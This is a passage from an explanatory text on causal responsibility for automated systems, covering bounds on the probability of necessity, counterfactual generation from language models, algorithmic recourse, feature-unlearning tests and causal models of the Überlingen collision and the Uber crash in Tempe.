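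A rerun also doesn't show what the scorer will do with other inputs. The engineer could try every income from 0 to 100,000 and draw an accurate curve for this applicant, but her neighbour's curve might look quite different. A form with only twenty yes-or-no questions has more than a million possible combinations of answers, so trying them all is impractical. This limitation matters less for assigning responsibility, because the modified Halpern-Pearl definition applies to one event at a time, which needs only a few reruns.

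### A component that answers at random

Many AI systems pick their outputs partly by chance. A structural causal model can represent such a component by treating the random draw as another outside variable, U, which makes the draw part of the context. The scorer's equation becomes S = f(A, U). But most logs don't record the draw, and a rerun makes a new one, so the rerun shows what the scorer might do, not what it would have done on this occasion.

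Say that engineers rerun this one application thousands of times. The scorer returns "high risk" 90% of the time with the misread income and 60% of the time with the correct one. On the day, the income was misread and the score was "high risk". The probability of necessity is the chance that the score would not have been "high risk" without the misreading, given that both in fact occurred:

PN = P(S would have been 0 if A had been 0 | A = 1 and S = 1)

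In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000), Tian and Pearl worked out what such percentages imply about this number. Every random draw belongs to one of four groups: those that give "high risk" on both incomes, only on the misread income, only on the correct income, or on neither. Let *a* be the percentage of draws that give "high risk" on both. The 90% figure means that 90 − *a* give it only on the misread income, and the 60% figure means that 60 − *a* give it only on the correct one, leaving *a* − 50 that give it on neither. No group can be negative, so *a* lies between 50 and 60.

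That day's draw was one of the 90% that give "high risk" on the misread income, so PN = (90 − *a*)/90. The table shows both ends of the range and one point in between.

| Assumption about the draws | High on either income | High only if misread | High only if correct | High on neither | PN | Document reader's expected degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The error can only push the score up | 60% | 30% | 0% | 10% | 1/3 | 1/6 |
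| The two runs are independent | 54% | 36% | 6% | 4% | 0.4 | 1/5 |
| As many draws as possible respond to the income | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% | 4/9 | 2/9 |

The document reader's expected degree of responsibility is half of PN, because its degree is 1/2 if the misreading changed the score and 0 if it did not. In the actual event the degree was either 1/2 or 0, but nobody recorded which, so the figures in the last column are averages over the possible cases.

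In general, if p₁ is the chance of the outcome with the suspected cause and p₀ the chance without it,

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

Tian and Pearl proved that these bounds are sharp, so nobody can narrow them without further assumptions. Every row of the table gives the same 90% and 60%, so more reruns would make the estimates of those two percentages more precise but would not narrow the range of 1/3 to 4/9.

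The lower bound equals PN if the misreading can never turn a high score into a low one, an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. This seems reasonable when an income is misread as too low, though a learned scorer may have picked up odd patterns that violate it. Separate reruns cannot check the assumption, because each run shows what a draw gives on only one of the two incomes.

The bounds also assume that the random draw was independent of the misreading. This assumption would fail if, for example, an overloaded server both garbled the documents and switched the scorer to a cruder setting.

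A range can still be enough for a decision. Here even the top of the range is below one half, so the misreading was not necessary for the score by a "more likely than not" standard. But the range settles the question here only because "high risk" was common with both incomes. If the scorer had returned it 2% of the time with the misread income and 1% with the correct one, PN could lie anywhere from 1/2 to 1.

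### What a better record adds

More information about the event itself can change the bounds on PN when more reruns cannot. Suppose the scorer is a language model that receives each application with one of two sets of instructions, chosen by a coin toss. With the first set, it always returns "high risk", whatever the income. With the second, it does so 80% of the time on the misread income and 20% of the time on the correct one. The averages across the two sets are the same 90% and 60%. But if the log shows that the first set was used, PN is 0, and if it shows the second, PN is between 3/4 and 1. One extra field in the log would therefore either reduce the document reader's expected degree of responsibility to 0 or raise it to at least 3/8.

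In *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, Kuroki (2012) used additional measured variables to derive narrower bounds of this kind. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends the idea to knowledge of the causal structure, since each arrow investigators can rule out removes some possible explanations for the data. The people who built an engineered system can provide much of that knowledge.

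Tian and Pearl also show that combining experiments with ordinary records can sometimes settle a case. In their invented lawsuit, Mr A took a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 in 1,000 people not given it. These figures alone suggest that the drug probably did not kill him. Outside the trial, half the patients chose to take the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of them died, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who did not take it. Together, the two sets of figures imply that Mr A would have survived without the drug.

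Since the avoiders are half of all patients, their deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 patients overall. That equals the death rate the trial found when nobody took the drug, so the avoiders account for all the patients who would die without it. Nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, so PN for Mr A is 1.

Tian and Pearl chose the numbers in their example to make the point, and the example works only because the patients' choices contained information about their health. The scorer's random draw contains no information about whether the document reader made a mistake, so for this application, ordinary records would only give the same 90% and 60%.

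### Keeping the random draw

The most direct remedy is to save the random draw. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, draws one at random.

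Their sampler uses the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest total. If the random numbers are drawn independently from the standard Gumbel distribution, each token is picked with exactly the probability the model assigned it. To generate a counterfactual, one changes the text, recomputes the probabilities with the model, adds the *same* random numbers to their logarithms and again picks the token with the largest total.

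Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step, a short list of integers from which the program can recreate the random numbers. Storing a random number for every token in the vocabulary at every step would take a lot of space. Restarting from the same seed is not enough, because if the input includes part of the old answer, the random numbers no longer line up with the tokens they originally helped to pick.

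In one demonstration, the model Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure island and ends up with nothing. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve and kept the random draws the same. The new story began the same way but diverged, and it ended with the captain kissing her long-lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words of the story. By the but-for test, the name was a cause of the sad ending in this one run, but that is almost useless as an explanation.

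The method was more informative about bias. Chatzi and colleagues had the same model invent census records. The median incomes of the fictional men and women were identical, so comparing them showed no sign of bias. But when the researchers changed a man's record to a woman's and kept the same random draws, the income usually stayed the same or fell. When they changed a woman's record to a man's, it usually stayed the same or rose.

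### One set of probabilities, several counterfactuals

Fixing the random draw gives a single answer, but which answer depends on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose the bank's scorer can return "high", "medium" or "low", with these probabilities:

| | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread income | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Correct income | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The income was misread and the scorer returned "medium". Inverse transform sampling lists the options in a fixed order and draws a number between 0 and 100 to pick one. If the order is high, medium, low, the number must have been between 50 and 75. On the correct income, any number above 50 gives "low", so the score would certainly have been "low". If the order is medium, high, low, the number must have been below 25, which gives "medium" on either income, so the score would certainly have stayed the same.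 With the Gumbel-max trick, the score would have stayed "medium" with probability 0.8 and become "low" with probability 0.2. The two orderings and the Gumbel-max trick all produce exactly the percentages in the table, so no test of the scorer's outputs could reveal which one it uses.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed a condition called counterfactual stability to rule out the stranger answers. Under this condition, the outcome can switch to another option only if that option's probability rose by a larger factor than the original option's. The Gumbel-max trick always satisfies it. With only two options, the condition implies monotonicity, so it gives a PN of 1/3 for the bank's original scorer.

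However, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) note in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that other mechanisms also satisfy stability and may give different counterfactuals. They prove that the Gumbel distribution is the only possibility if each option gets a fixed score plus independent noise from a common distribution, and the option with the highest total is chosen. But they justify that assumption mainly by its long use in research on human choice. Chatzi and colleagues report that other researchers have argued that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

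Chatzi and colleagues found that both Gumbel-max and inverse transform sampling produced text closer to the original than fresh random draws did, and that Gumbel-max came closest. The methods therefore differ in practice, but closeness to the original is not evidence that a counterfactual is correct. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel-max method always raises the probability of the token that occurred, which can mislead when the same token means something else in the new situation. If an agent answered "B" to a multiple-choice question and the counterfactual reorders the options, the method still favours "B".

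Whether the sampler is known matters a good deal for responsibility. If a deployed system uses the Gumbel-max trick and saves its generator states, the counterfactual is a fact about the program. The same is true of inverse transform sampling, but the counterfactual may then depend on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary, which is a poor basis for blame. Ravfogel and colleagues also handle text whose random numbers nobody saved. They work out which numbers could have produced the text, sample from those, and generate the counterfactual. This method assumes the Gumbel mechanism, and an investigator who has no evidence for it should report the whole range from 1/3 to 4/9.

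### Unknown equations outside the software

So far, only the scorer's inner workings have been unknown. A refused applicant is more likely to ask about the world outside the scorer, such as whether she would get the loan if she found a better-paid job. Advice on what she could change to get a different decision is called algorithmic recourse. A higher income would probably also change her savings, and perhaps the amount she needs to borrow, but the equations for these effects are unknown.

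Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, prove that no amount or type of data can in general guarantee such advice without the true equations, unless the recommended action affects none of the person's other characteristics. Their proof uses two models that share an outside variable, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K. Under certain conditions, one model sets a characteristic equal to that number, and the other sets it equal to K minus that number. Either way the characteristic is spread evenly from 0 to K, so no observation or experiment can distinguish the models. But if a person's record reveals that the number was 0, and an action then creates those conditions, one model predicts that the characteristic will be 0 and the other predicts K.

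In practice the damage depends on how closely the advice is cut. Karimi and colleagues simulated loan applicants with seven characteristics, including education, income and savings, and looked for the cheapest change that would get each one a loan. They then checked the advice against the true equations, which they had written themselves. These are the results for a simple scorer based on logistic regression:

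| How the equations were obtained | Advice that worked | Average cost of the change |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| Straight lines fitted to data | 19% | 15.4 |
| Flexible curves fitted to data | 41% | 15.6 |
| Averaging over many possible equations, with a safety margin | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people, with a safety margin | 93–94% | 21.7–23.7 |

The straight-line method asked applicants for only slightly too little change on average, yet its advice failed for four in five of them. The smallest sufficient change takes an applicant just over the decision threshold, so a small error leaves her just short of it. When the scorer was a random forest instead, the same method succeeded 94% of the time. When the equations are unknown, it is therefore reasonable to ask applicants to do somewhat more than the best estimate requires. Here, that meant about 14%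 more change than perfect knowledge would have required.

The 100% is not guaranteed, because the averaging method assumes that chance influences are simply added to each characteristic. In another simulation where this was false, its advice worked 95% of the time. All the methods except the one with the true equations still relied on a correct causal graph and no hidden common causes.

### Inputs that could not occur

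Whether the question is about the misread income or a better-paid job also determines what an engineer should change in a rerun. Suppose the applicant has debts of 12,000 and the bank's software calculated her ratio of debt to income as 50%, using the misread income of 24,000. If the engineer changes the income to 42,000 but leaves the ratio at 50%, the scorer receives a file that no applicant could have. Its output is not f(0), and may be meaningless because its training may not have prepared it for such files. The engineer should recalculate the ratio as 29% but leave her savings as they are, because her real income was 42,000 all along. If the question were about a better-paid job, the savings would have to change as well.

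Mazhar and Galhotra built a test around this distinction in *CAFÉ*. The test is for feature unlearning, in which a developer tries to make a trained model stop using a particular input. In their example, a lender must stop using applicants' precise location and removes it from the model. A check that changes only the location then shows no effect. But the model still uses commuting distance, which depends on location, so moving house still changes an applicant's score.

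The test treats the model as a closed box. The user provides a causal graph of the inputs that depend on the one being tested. The program sets that input to two different values, uses data to estimate how the dependent inputs would respond, and compares the model's two predictions. The estimates preserve each person's individual differences. For example, if someone's commute was longer than would be expected from their location alone, it stays longer by the same amount.

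Mazhar and Galhotra tried this on two standard simulated networks, one about car insurance and one about patient monitoring. For each network, they had 60 models that still depended on the supposedly removed input and 15 that did not. The test caught all the dependent models and raised no false alarms. Checks that changed only that input caught 75% of the dependent models. They caught none of those retrained without the input, although 84% and 93% of its influence survived through other inputs.

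Mazhar and Galhotra had no true causal graph for real census data and supplied only a rough ordering of the variables. They estimated that a model retrained without the sex column kept 94% of its dependence on sex, much of it through a column that recorded whether a person was a husband or a wife.

Since the graph is only a declaration, its errors matter, and they are not symmetrical:

- *An arrow too many.* A false arrow from the removed input to something the model does use made the test raise alarms on 93% and 80% of the innocent models. The program's own breakdown traced these alarms to the false arrow.
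- *An arrow too few.* Deleting the arrow to the most influential dependent input hid no failures, because the influence also travelled by other routes. A route that is missing from the graph altogether goes untested.
- *Wrong equations.* These changed the estimated size of the influence but could not create an alarm by themselves. If a deterministic model ignores the input and everything declared to depend on it, its two predictions are always identical.

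With a rough graph and poor equations, a tester can establish whether a model uses an input at all, but measuring the size of the influence requires better ones. An investigator who wants to clear a party should therefore include every doubtful arrow in the graph. If the test still shows no influence, the result is convincing, but if it shows one, the investigator should check those arrows before blaming anyone.

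The total can also hide large effects that nearly cancel. In one simulation, two routes carried effects of +0.53 and −0.50. A tester who looked only at the sum could conclude that the input hardly mattered, even though the model relied on it heavily in two places. The evidence is limited to small networks and one image model, and Mazhar and Galhotra leave text as an open problem. With text, it is hard to say which other sentences in a letter should change when one fact in it does.

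### Models that have changed or disappeared

All these methods require running the component as it was. If the vendor has withdrawn the scorer, f(0) is unknown again, and the bank has only its records of past decisions. Tian and Pearl show that, given such records alone, the probability of necessity could be anything from 0 to 1.

The records become useful if misreadings happen at random. The bank can then compare past applicants whose incomes were misread with similar applicants whose incomes were not, and use the comparison in place of the missing reruns. The resulting bounds describe applicants like this one as a group, so they may understate or overstate the document reader's responsibility in her case. The comparison is misleading if misreadings mostly happen to people who photograph their documents with cheap phones and those people tend to get worse scores anyway.

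If the vendor has replaced the scorer, an engineer who runs the new version instead should at least check that it returns "high risk" on the misread income, as the old one did. Passing this check is only weak evidence that the two versions behave alike, since a scorer that rates nearly everyone as high risk would also pass.

A vendor's assurance that an update changed only one thing also deserves some suspicion. Ravfogel and colleagues used a well-known method to edit GPT2-XL, an older language model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They then used the edited model to regenerate unrelated text, starting from random Wikipedia sentences and reusing the same random draws. The new versions differed from the originals by roughly 10–15%, even though this editing method was the most precise they tried. When they regenerated sentences about the Louvre, 45% still placed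 it in Paris.

Hosted models, which customers reach over the internet, often don't reproduce their earlier outputs exactly, even when the vendor announces no change. A bank that may have to explain its decisions later should therefore keep a runnable copy of the scorer, or rerun disputed files before the old version is gone.

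## Causal reconstructions of accidents and system designs

Investigators can't rerun a fatal crash the way an engineer can rescore a disputed loan application, so they have to find its cause by reasoning over a model of it. Since 2019, Alexander Pretschner's group at the Technical University of Munich has built causal models of aircraft, drones and cars, along with software that applies the modified Halpern-Pearl definition to them. The computation has proved fairly easy, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing the graph and the equations.

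### From engineering documents to equations

Engineers in safety-critical industries already draw diagrams of how failures and attacks can happen. A fault tree starts from an accident and works down to the component failures that could produce it, linking them with "and" and "or" gates. An attack tree does the same for a break-in, starting from the attacker's goal. A timed failure propagation graph shows how one failure leads to another and how long each step takes. *Practical causal models for cyber-physical systems* (Ibrahim, Kacianka and colleagues, 2019) converts all three into Halpern-Pearl models, merges them into one and applies the result to a drone.

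Kacianka, Ibrahim and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Causal Models from Machines into Humans*, set out the conversion for trees. Each node becomes a variable that equals 1 if the failure or attack step happened, and each gate becomes an equation. For example, a hacker who wants to disable a car's collision avoidance system needs access to the car's network and a weakness in the system's control unit:

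Hack = Access and Exploit

The nodes at the bottom of the tree, called leaves, have nothing below them to compute their values from. Each leaf instead copies the value of its own outside variable. The leaves aren't outside variables themselves because the Halpern-Pearl definition never counts those as causes. Logs, sensors or witnesses supply the outside values for a particular accident.

A model made this way can only contain failures that somebody thought of when drawing the tree. Kacianka and colleagues note that this makes it less useful than one might expect for deciding which sensors to add, since engineers already have sensors for most of those failures.

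Drivers are harder to model than brakes. Kacianka and colleagues model a car that joins a motorway and hits either the car in front or a car in the next lane. They took their driver model from research on how people merge, which describes what a competent driver does, such as checking the mirror and the blind-spot warning. A crash model has to describe a driver failing to do these things, so they inverted the description by hand.

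Because of a mistake in the published equations, the model cannot produce, in any context, one of the two accidents it is supposed to explain, the collision with the car in the next lane. The driver can neglect the left mirror only if a variable called CheckSpeed equals 1, but that value also makes the driver let the other car pass, which prevents the crash. For the other accident, the driver and the collision avoidance system both had to fail, according to the text, but the equation for the missing brake command joins the two failures with "or". As a result, neither failure is a but-for cause of the missing command, whereas each would be if the equation used "and".

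Such mistakes are easy to make, but they are not hard to find once the equations are written out. A prose account of the same accident could contain the same contradictions without anyone noticing.

### Why preemption has to be added by hand

A fault tree shows which failures would be enough to cause an accident, but when two such failures occur, an ordinary "or" gate does not record which one caused it. The rock-throwing model has the same limitation if it leaves out whose rock hit the bottle. A modeller who knows that failure P preempted failure Q has to add "and not P" to the equation for Q.

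*Actual Causality Canvas*, by Ibrahim, Klesel and colleagues, describes several grounds for doing so. One event may have come first, or one component may override another, as a drone pilot's remote control overrides the autopilot. The ground can even be a contractual obligation, such as a sensor manufacturer's duty to tell the drone's operator about a software patch. This last ground is questionable because it puts a duty into equations meant to describe only what affected what.

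Ibrahim, Rehwald and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Model Extraction from Attack Trees to Attribute Malicious Insiders Attacks*, consider the theft of a company's master encryption key by one of its own administrators. The attack tree describes how to steal the key but not who might do it, so they copy parts of the tree for each suspect. The thief needs both a passphrase and the encrypted key. Copying the whole theft for each suspect leaves out the possibility that one administrator fetched the passphrase and another the key, whereas copying each step separately includes it.

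With two suspects, again called Suzy and Billy, a simplified model is:

Suzy decrypts = Suzy reads passphrase and Suzy reads key

Billy decrypts = Billy reads passphrase and Billy reads key and not (Suzy decrypts)

Key stolen = Suzy decrypts or Billy decrypts

Suppose the logs show that both administrators read both files. If we hold "Billy decrypts" at its actual value of 0 and undo Suzy's reading of the key, there is no theft, so Suzy's action is a cause and Billy's is not. In a test with eight suspects, the software returned this result in about 3 milliseconds, and Ibrahim and colleagues report that it was correct.

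But the verdict came from the last term in Billy's equation, which was based on a "suspiciousness" score. The score can reflect an employee's privileges, skill or criminal record, and Suzy's was higher. If Billy's had been higher, the term would have gone into Suzy's equation, and the same logs would have led to the verdict that Billy was the thief. Without the term, Suzy and Billy are jointly a cause and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which is all the logs support. The calculation makes a prior suspicion look like a finding about the event. A log entry for the decryption itself would be much better evidence.

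The direction of preemption can also reflect a view about who ought to have acted. When a driver and an automatic system both fail to brake, Kacianka and colleagues let the driver's failure preempt the system's if a person must supervise the car, and the reverse if the car is fully autonomous. They say neither model is right or wrong outside its context. That is reasonable for a design document, but after a crash the parties may disagree about whether the driver was supposed to be supervising, and anyone who chooses one of these models has already assumed an answer.

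### The Actual Causality Canvas

The Canvas is a free program in which an investigator imports or draws a causal graph, enters the facts of an event and asks whether something was a cause. Ibrahim and colleagues tried it on an air accident, drone crashes and a classifier.

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on board. The air traffic controller had an exceptionally heavy workload, maintenance work was disrupting communications, and the Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from the controller and from TCAS, the aircraft's automatic collision avoidance system. Earlier researchers had used the official reports to arrange 95 factors in a why-because graph, a diagram that links each event in an accident to the events that caused it. The Canvas team decided by inspection whether the factors that caused each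 event combined through "and" or "or".

The team first found that undoing all 31 leaf events would have prevented the collision. This is a weak result, since every other event in the graph descends from those 31. The team then found a minimal cause of 14 events, most of which contributed to the controller's late intervention. Undoing any 13 of the 14 would not have been enough, so this cause gives each event a degree of responsibility of no more than 1/14.

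The minimal cause is this large because the model uses "or" gates. If the modellers had instead required all 14 events to occur together, each one would be a but-for cause with degree 1. The official reports list what happened, but choosing between "and" and "or" gates requires a judgement about what would have happened if some of the events had not occurred.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the 14 events agree with the immediate cause named by the German accident investigators. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the why-because graph drew on the investigators' own work. Ibrahim's team had also added a rule that a failure by air traffic control preempts a failure of TCAS, so a TCAS failure cannot be a cause if air traffic control failed too.

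For the drone crashes, the team used real flight logs from users of an open-source quadcopter. They converted readings into events with simple rules, such as assuming that an engine had failed if the software commanded it to run at maximum for more than a second. In one crash this rule indicated an engine failure, and the team used the Canvas to confirm that the failure was a cause of the loss of altitude. But they set an event such as a gust of wind to 0 both when the log showed that it had not happened and when the drone had no sensor for it, so the model could not have found a cause that the drone was unable to record.

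In a second crash, the drone's path-planning and path-following software had both failed. The Canvas identified the path-following failure as the cause because the team had specified that failures closer to the drone's physical movement preempt those further back. For the Überlingen collision, the team had done roughly the opposite, letting the failure of air traffic control preempt that of the last safeguard. Both choices may have good reasons behind them, but neither followed from a general rule. The team could not check the results because the logs had no labels giving the true causes.

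The classifier was a table of features for telling spiders, beetles, bees and flies apart. To explain why an animal was a spider and not a beetle, the Canvas listed its legs, eyes, compound eyes and wings, the features on which the two rows of the table differ. The example involved no trained model, so it shows little about explaining a neural network, as Ibrahim and colleagues largely acknowledge.

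The program answers queries in under 6 seconds for models of 8,000 nodes. Ten graduate students, working in five groups, used it to build models and analyse drone crashes. All five groups reported that they could use it effectively, and one called it a "powerful utility that is easy to operate". They suggested adding an undo button. The trial did not measure whether the students found the right causes and had no comparison group.

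Speed and ease of use are worthwhile, but they don't show that the answers are correct. According to the insider-theft study, there are no established properties for judging whether a causal model is valid. Ibrahim and colleagues instead checked that their method reproduced the accepted models of two textbook puzzles, including the rock-throwing case. A stronger test would be to disable a drone's engine or GPS in flight, give the log to an investigator who doesn't know which was disabled, and count how often the model identifies it. This test isn't possible for Überlingen or the next case.

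### The Uber crash in Tempe

In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dimly lit road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision avoidance system, which interfered with Uber's computer control (Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020, *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*). A safety driver was on board but did not brake in time.

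Kacianka and Pretschner built a small model of the crash to compare ways of designing such a car. Each variable is 1 or 0:

- U: Uber acts on the driving software or on Volvo's emergency brake.
- V: Volvo has enabled the emergency brake.
- D: the safety driver tries to change the car's path.
- S: the driving software tries to change the car's path.
- E: the emergency brake tries to change the car's path.
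- T: the car takes evasive action.
- P: the car hits the pedestrian.

In every design, the emergency brake works only if Volvo has enabled it and Uber has not interfered, and the car hits the pedestrian unless it takes evasive action:

E = V and not U

P = not T

The remaining equations depend on how much control the driver has. The last column shows the but-for causes of the crash if U, V and D are all 0.

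| Design | Equations | But-for causes |
|---|---|---|
| The driver can take over | S = U; T = S or E or D | Uber, Volvo, driver |
| The driver's input goes through the software | S = U or D; T = S or E | Uber, Volvo, driver |
| The driver has no control | S = U; T = S or E | Uber, Volvo |

In the first design, which is closest to the real car, changing any one of U, V and D to 1 prevents the crash, so each party has a degree of responsibility of 1. The model therefore does not distinguish between the three parties, whose responsibility was already in dispute after the crash. Shapley values would give each a third, but only because the three variables play the same role in the equations.

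Kacianka and Pretschner's equations don't support their argument that Volvo, at least, can be ruled out because Uber disabled Volvo's brake. The variable U stands both for Uber's software taking action and for Uber disabling the brake. If U = 1, the brake is off, but the software steers or brakes and the pedestrian survives. If U = 0, the software does nothing, but Volvo can enable the brake. Uber has not disabled the brake in any crash the model can produce, so the model cannot represent the real crash, in which the brake was off and the software did nothing.

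The repair is to add a variable B, which equals 1 if Uber switches off the brake:

E = V and not B

The facts are now U = 0, B = 1, V = 1 and D = 0. Setting V to 0 would not have helped the pedestrian, so Volvo is not a cause. Uber's passive software, its decision to switch off the brake and the driver's inaction are each but-for causes. These findings also depend on V = 1, meaning that Volvo supplied a brake that would have worked. If V were 0, the missing brake and Uber's decision to switch off braking would together be a cause, and Volvo would have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

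The equations also assume that a working brake would certainly have prevented the collision. Volvo, which had an interest in making this argument, did so after the crash. If the assumption were wrong, switching off the brake would not be a cause either.

Even in the repaired model, the same facts allow different divisions of responsibility, depending on how one chooses to count the contributors. Counting Uber and the driver as two parties gives each a Shapley value of 1/2. Counting the software, the brake switch and the driver as three contributors gives each 1/3, so Uber's total for the software and the switch is 2/3.

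### What the accident report adds

*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, summarises the findings that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published in 2019. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and her bicycle, and each time it lost the record of her path, so it could not predict where she was going in time to give a useful warning. The car's braking ability was limited, so Uber relied on the safety driver to intervene in an emergency. The driver was distracted and reacted too late. The NTSB also criticised the regulator's weak oversight of such testing.

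These findings expose two gaps in the model. The equation S = U means that the software does whatever Uber wants, yet it failed in a way that Uber presumably did not want. The equations have no separate variable for the learned component. The model also has no arrow from the software to the driver, which rules out an earlier warning making her look up.

To include that possibility, let W = 1 if the software gives a timely warning, and write the driver's equation as D = g(W). The driver got no timely warning and did not act in time, so g(0) = 0. The value of g(1) is unknown, like the score on the correct income in the refused loan example. If g(1) = 1, the late warning was a but-for cause of Herzberg's death. If g(1) = 0, a better classifier would not have saved Herzberg by warning the driver sooner.

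Engineers with the recorded sensor data and the original software could find out when a more stable classifier would have warned the driver, but they cannot rerun the driver's response. Driving simulator tests could show how often distracted drivers react to such a warning in time. This would give a probability that the late warning mattered, or at least bounds on it, but the estimate would be for drivers in general rather than this one.

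Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and Uber settled the family's civil claim without admitting liability. The driver was indicted for negligent homicide, but her case ended in 2023 with the lesser offence of endangerment. These outcomes neither confirm nor refute the causal model, because a settlement produces no finding on causation and the driver's prosecution concerned her conduct and duties, which the variable D does not describe.

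### Late, weak and partial failures

Because each variable must be 0 or 1, the model can only record the driver's late reaction as D = 0. Kacianka and Pretschner acknowledge that most real causal models will not be binary, and that it is then tricky to define what it means for a party to have done "something else".

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second detects a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it hits her. Brakes capable of 6 metres per second squared would have stopped it in under 19 metres. Detecting her at 25 metres would also have prevented the collision. The brakes and the sensor are therefore both but-for causes. But if the best brakes on the market reach only 5.5 metres per second squared, a car fitted with them would need about 20.5 metres and would still hit her. Whether the brakes were a cause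 depends on which alternatives the modeller allows, and a standard for acceptable brakes would guide that choice better than the equations would.

Researchers have extended the Halpern-Pearl definition to systems in which timing matters and quantities change continuously. *Causal Analysis and Repair of Systems*, a 2022 dissertation, adapts the definition of a cause to real-time models of devices such as pacemakers. It also uses an automated search for causes to assess the design of an autonomous driving assistant, which must keep driving after a component fails because a driver may not take over. In more recent work on continuous systems, an intervention can replace a variable's entire course over time, such as a car's changing speed. Unless the modeller adds the laws of motion as a constraint, the search may find a "cause" that depends on an alternative motion no car could perform. These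 methods mostly help engineers debug designs they can simulate. Engineers can check a proposed cause by changing it and running the simulation again.

### Accountability as a pattern in the graph

Kacianka and Pretschner also use causal graphs before an accident, to check whether a design could satisfy a given definition of accountability. They translate each definition into a pattern of arrows. Under Lindberg's definition, an agent must affect the outcome, either directly or through something in between, as when a driver turns the wheels through power steering. The agent must also affect the principal, who receives the account. The designer chooses an event, lists the people and companies that might answer for it, looks for the pattern, and changes the design if it is missing.

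In the first Tempe design, such a path leads from each of the three parties to the collision. None of the designs contains a principal, so Kacianka and Pretschner assign that role to the authorities. Kacianka and colleagues observe that the principal might be Uber, the safety driver or a regulator, and that each would apply a different standard. A regulator cares about road safety, whereas Uber may mainly want to avoid bad publicity.

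The patterns capture only part of what the definitions mean. Lindberg's and Bovens's definitions produce the same graph, although they differ on sanctions and on when an agent must report. A definition from psychology requires only that people *believe* somebody may check their conduct, so the arrow to the principal need not exist. Companies often use a RACI chart, which lists who is responsible for a task, who is accountable for it, whom to consult and whom to inform. Its pattern must include consultation, but there is no time for a car to consult anyone in an emergency. Designs with the same graph may behave in opposite ways, and equivalent designs may have different graphs because one can always insert a step between a cause and its effect.

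The method exposes a conflict of interest. Accountability is clearest in the design that gives the driver no control, because Uber is the only remaining agent once it has disabled Volvo's brake. But Kacianka and Pretschner remark that a manufacturer may prefer to keep a human in the loop, because it is then not clearly accountable for the system's wrong decisions.

### What need not be logged

Kacianka and Pretschner also use the graph to argue that a company can sometimes log less. Suppose engineers want to know how much the driving software affects the car's path in general. They cannot simply compare runs in which the software acted with runs in which it did not, because Uber's decisions affect both the software and the emergency brake. This creates a misleading connection, called a back-door path:

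S ← U → E → T

Statisticians can block the path by comparing only runs with the same value of U, or only runs with the same value of E. Either is enough, so the company does not have to log both variables. This saves money and can protect privacy.

The argument is valid for the graph, but the equations raise a problem. In the first and third designs S = U, so once U is held fixed, the software's behavior never varies and there is nothing to compare. Logging E would work, unlike logging U. Kacianka and Pretschner concede that binary models illustrate this poorly, and suggest imagining software and a brake that each contribute varying amounts.

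A more serious limitation is that the argument concerns an average effect, whereas finding the cause of one crash requires the context, including the values of U and V. If the log recorded only that the emergency brake did nothing, nobody could tell whether Volvo had never enabled it or Uber had switched it off. That difference determines whether Volvo has any responsibility. A log designed to estimate the software's effect could therefore omit the facts that the parties dispute.

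Kacianka and Pretschner suggest that a company could also justify not recording skin colour or religion by showing that these attributes have no causal influence. Reading the code may be enough to show this for a hand-written rule, but a learned component has to be tested for that influence, which usually requires the sensitive data for at least some people.

### The York responsibility models

Ryan and colleagues at the University of York treat the Tempe crash as a safety engineering problem. They consider RACI charts too coarse for systems with learned components, to which many suppliers and developers contribute. Their diagrams link actors to decisions, actions and omissions, and label each link with a kind of responsibility. A person or institution can have a role, be a cause, be legally liable or be morally answerable, meaning that others can fairly ask them for a justification. An AI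 system can have a task too, but if the task goes wrong, it can be a cause but not liable or answerable.

Two diagrams describe the crash. The first shows who was supposed to do what. The second adds words such as "late" or "insufficient" to the tasks that went wrong and changes the responsibility labels to match. The software's task of warning about collisions becomes a late warning, for which the software is only causally responsible. Uber becomes answerable for an insufficient risk assessment and for not monitoring the driver properly. The driver becomes answerable for insufficient monitoring and for intervening late, and criminally liable for endangerment.

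The two approaches cover the NTSB's findings quite differently:

| Finding | Kacianka and Pretschner | Ryan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable classification, late warning | Not separate from Uber's intentions | A causal contribution by the software |
| Driver reacted too late | D = 0 | Driver answerable |
| Uber did not monitor the driver properly | Absent | Uber answerable |
| Pedestrian crossed where it was illegal | Absent | A causal contribution by the pedestrian |
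| Weak regulation | Absent | Regulator included |

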